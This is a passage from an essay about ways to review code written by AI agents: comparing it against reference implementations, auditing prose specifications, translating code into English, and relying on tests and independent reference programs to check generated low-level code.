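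A trained model has a similar problem. A short program in the style of microgpt can run the model's calculations slowly and be used to check a fast version. But both programs use the same parameters, which contain what the model has learned. If the model mistakes a wolf for a dog, both programs will too. When engineers train a small model to imitate a larger one, the larger model is a slower counterpart, but a reviewer would learn very little from reading its parameters. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit, and their audits would not require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does.

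### Reviewing prose instead

Some researchers propose that people review a description in ordinary language instead of either the reference or the optimized code. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) started with a 926-word specification, written by a language model, for a simple coding agent. Claude Code turned it into a working program, which then wrote another version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus checked both versions by hand against the specification and concluded that reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of the code.

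An engineer can read a 926-word prose specification in under five minutes, and people who don't program can read it too. Prose can also leave a choice open, such as the order of records with equal keys, whereas an ordinary reference implementation returns one particular order. Prose has less of an advantage as specifications grow. Monperrus suggests a limit of 1,500 words or 15 minutes. At that rate, the 34,900-word specification of Attractor, a larger project he cites, would take almost six hours to read.

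The main difficulty with a written description is that nobody can run it to check what it means. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), an AI system wrote standard utility programs from their manuals alone, and even this well-established documentation turned out to be ambiguous and incomplete.

Monperrus proposes giving the specification to two engineers or language models and checking whether their programs behave alike. This is a good way to find ambiguities, but it can't find mistakes that both make. In his N-version experiment with coding agents, many programs written from one specification contained the same error about circles.

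In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead generate the prose from the finished code. Their system translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the text describes what the program actually does. They studied mistakes in programs written by two language models and judged that a reader of the English text could recognize 156 of 191 from one model and 169 of 203 from the other. They had the tests and error messages when they made these judgments, so an ordinary reader would probably catch fewer. Most of the remaining mistakes concerned details of Python and its libraries. More than 40 percent of the recognizable mistakes arose because the original request had left something out, and someone who reviewed only the request could easily have missed them.

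Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, asks why anyone should write readable source code if nobody reads it. People would instead maintain requirements, interfaces and tests, and agents would generate low-level code directly. The development platform GeneXus is a precedent. Its users edited descriptions of their data and business rules, and it generated the Cobol or Java code. But GeneXus always translated the same description in the same way. Because an agent may not, as Di Santi acknowledges, its output needs an outside check.

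In one of Di Santi's experiments, an AI system wrote ten separate programs in LLVM's low-level language, which compilers use as a step toward machine code. Each program decides whether a user may do something, under rules in which a denial overrides a permission. All ten passed the tests, which included 1,000 random requests and compared each program's answers with those of an independently written reference. Di Santi no longer needed the product's code to be readable, but still relied on a second program to check whether the product was right.

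It is too early to say how well teams do when they review specifications instead of code. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) favor the practice in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, but they know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured its effects on teams.
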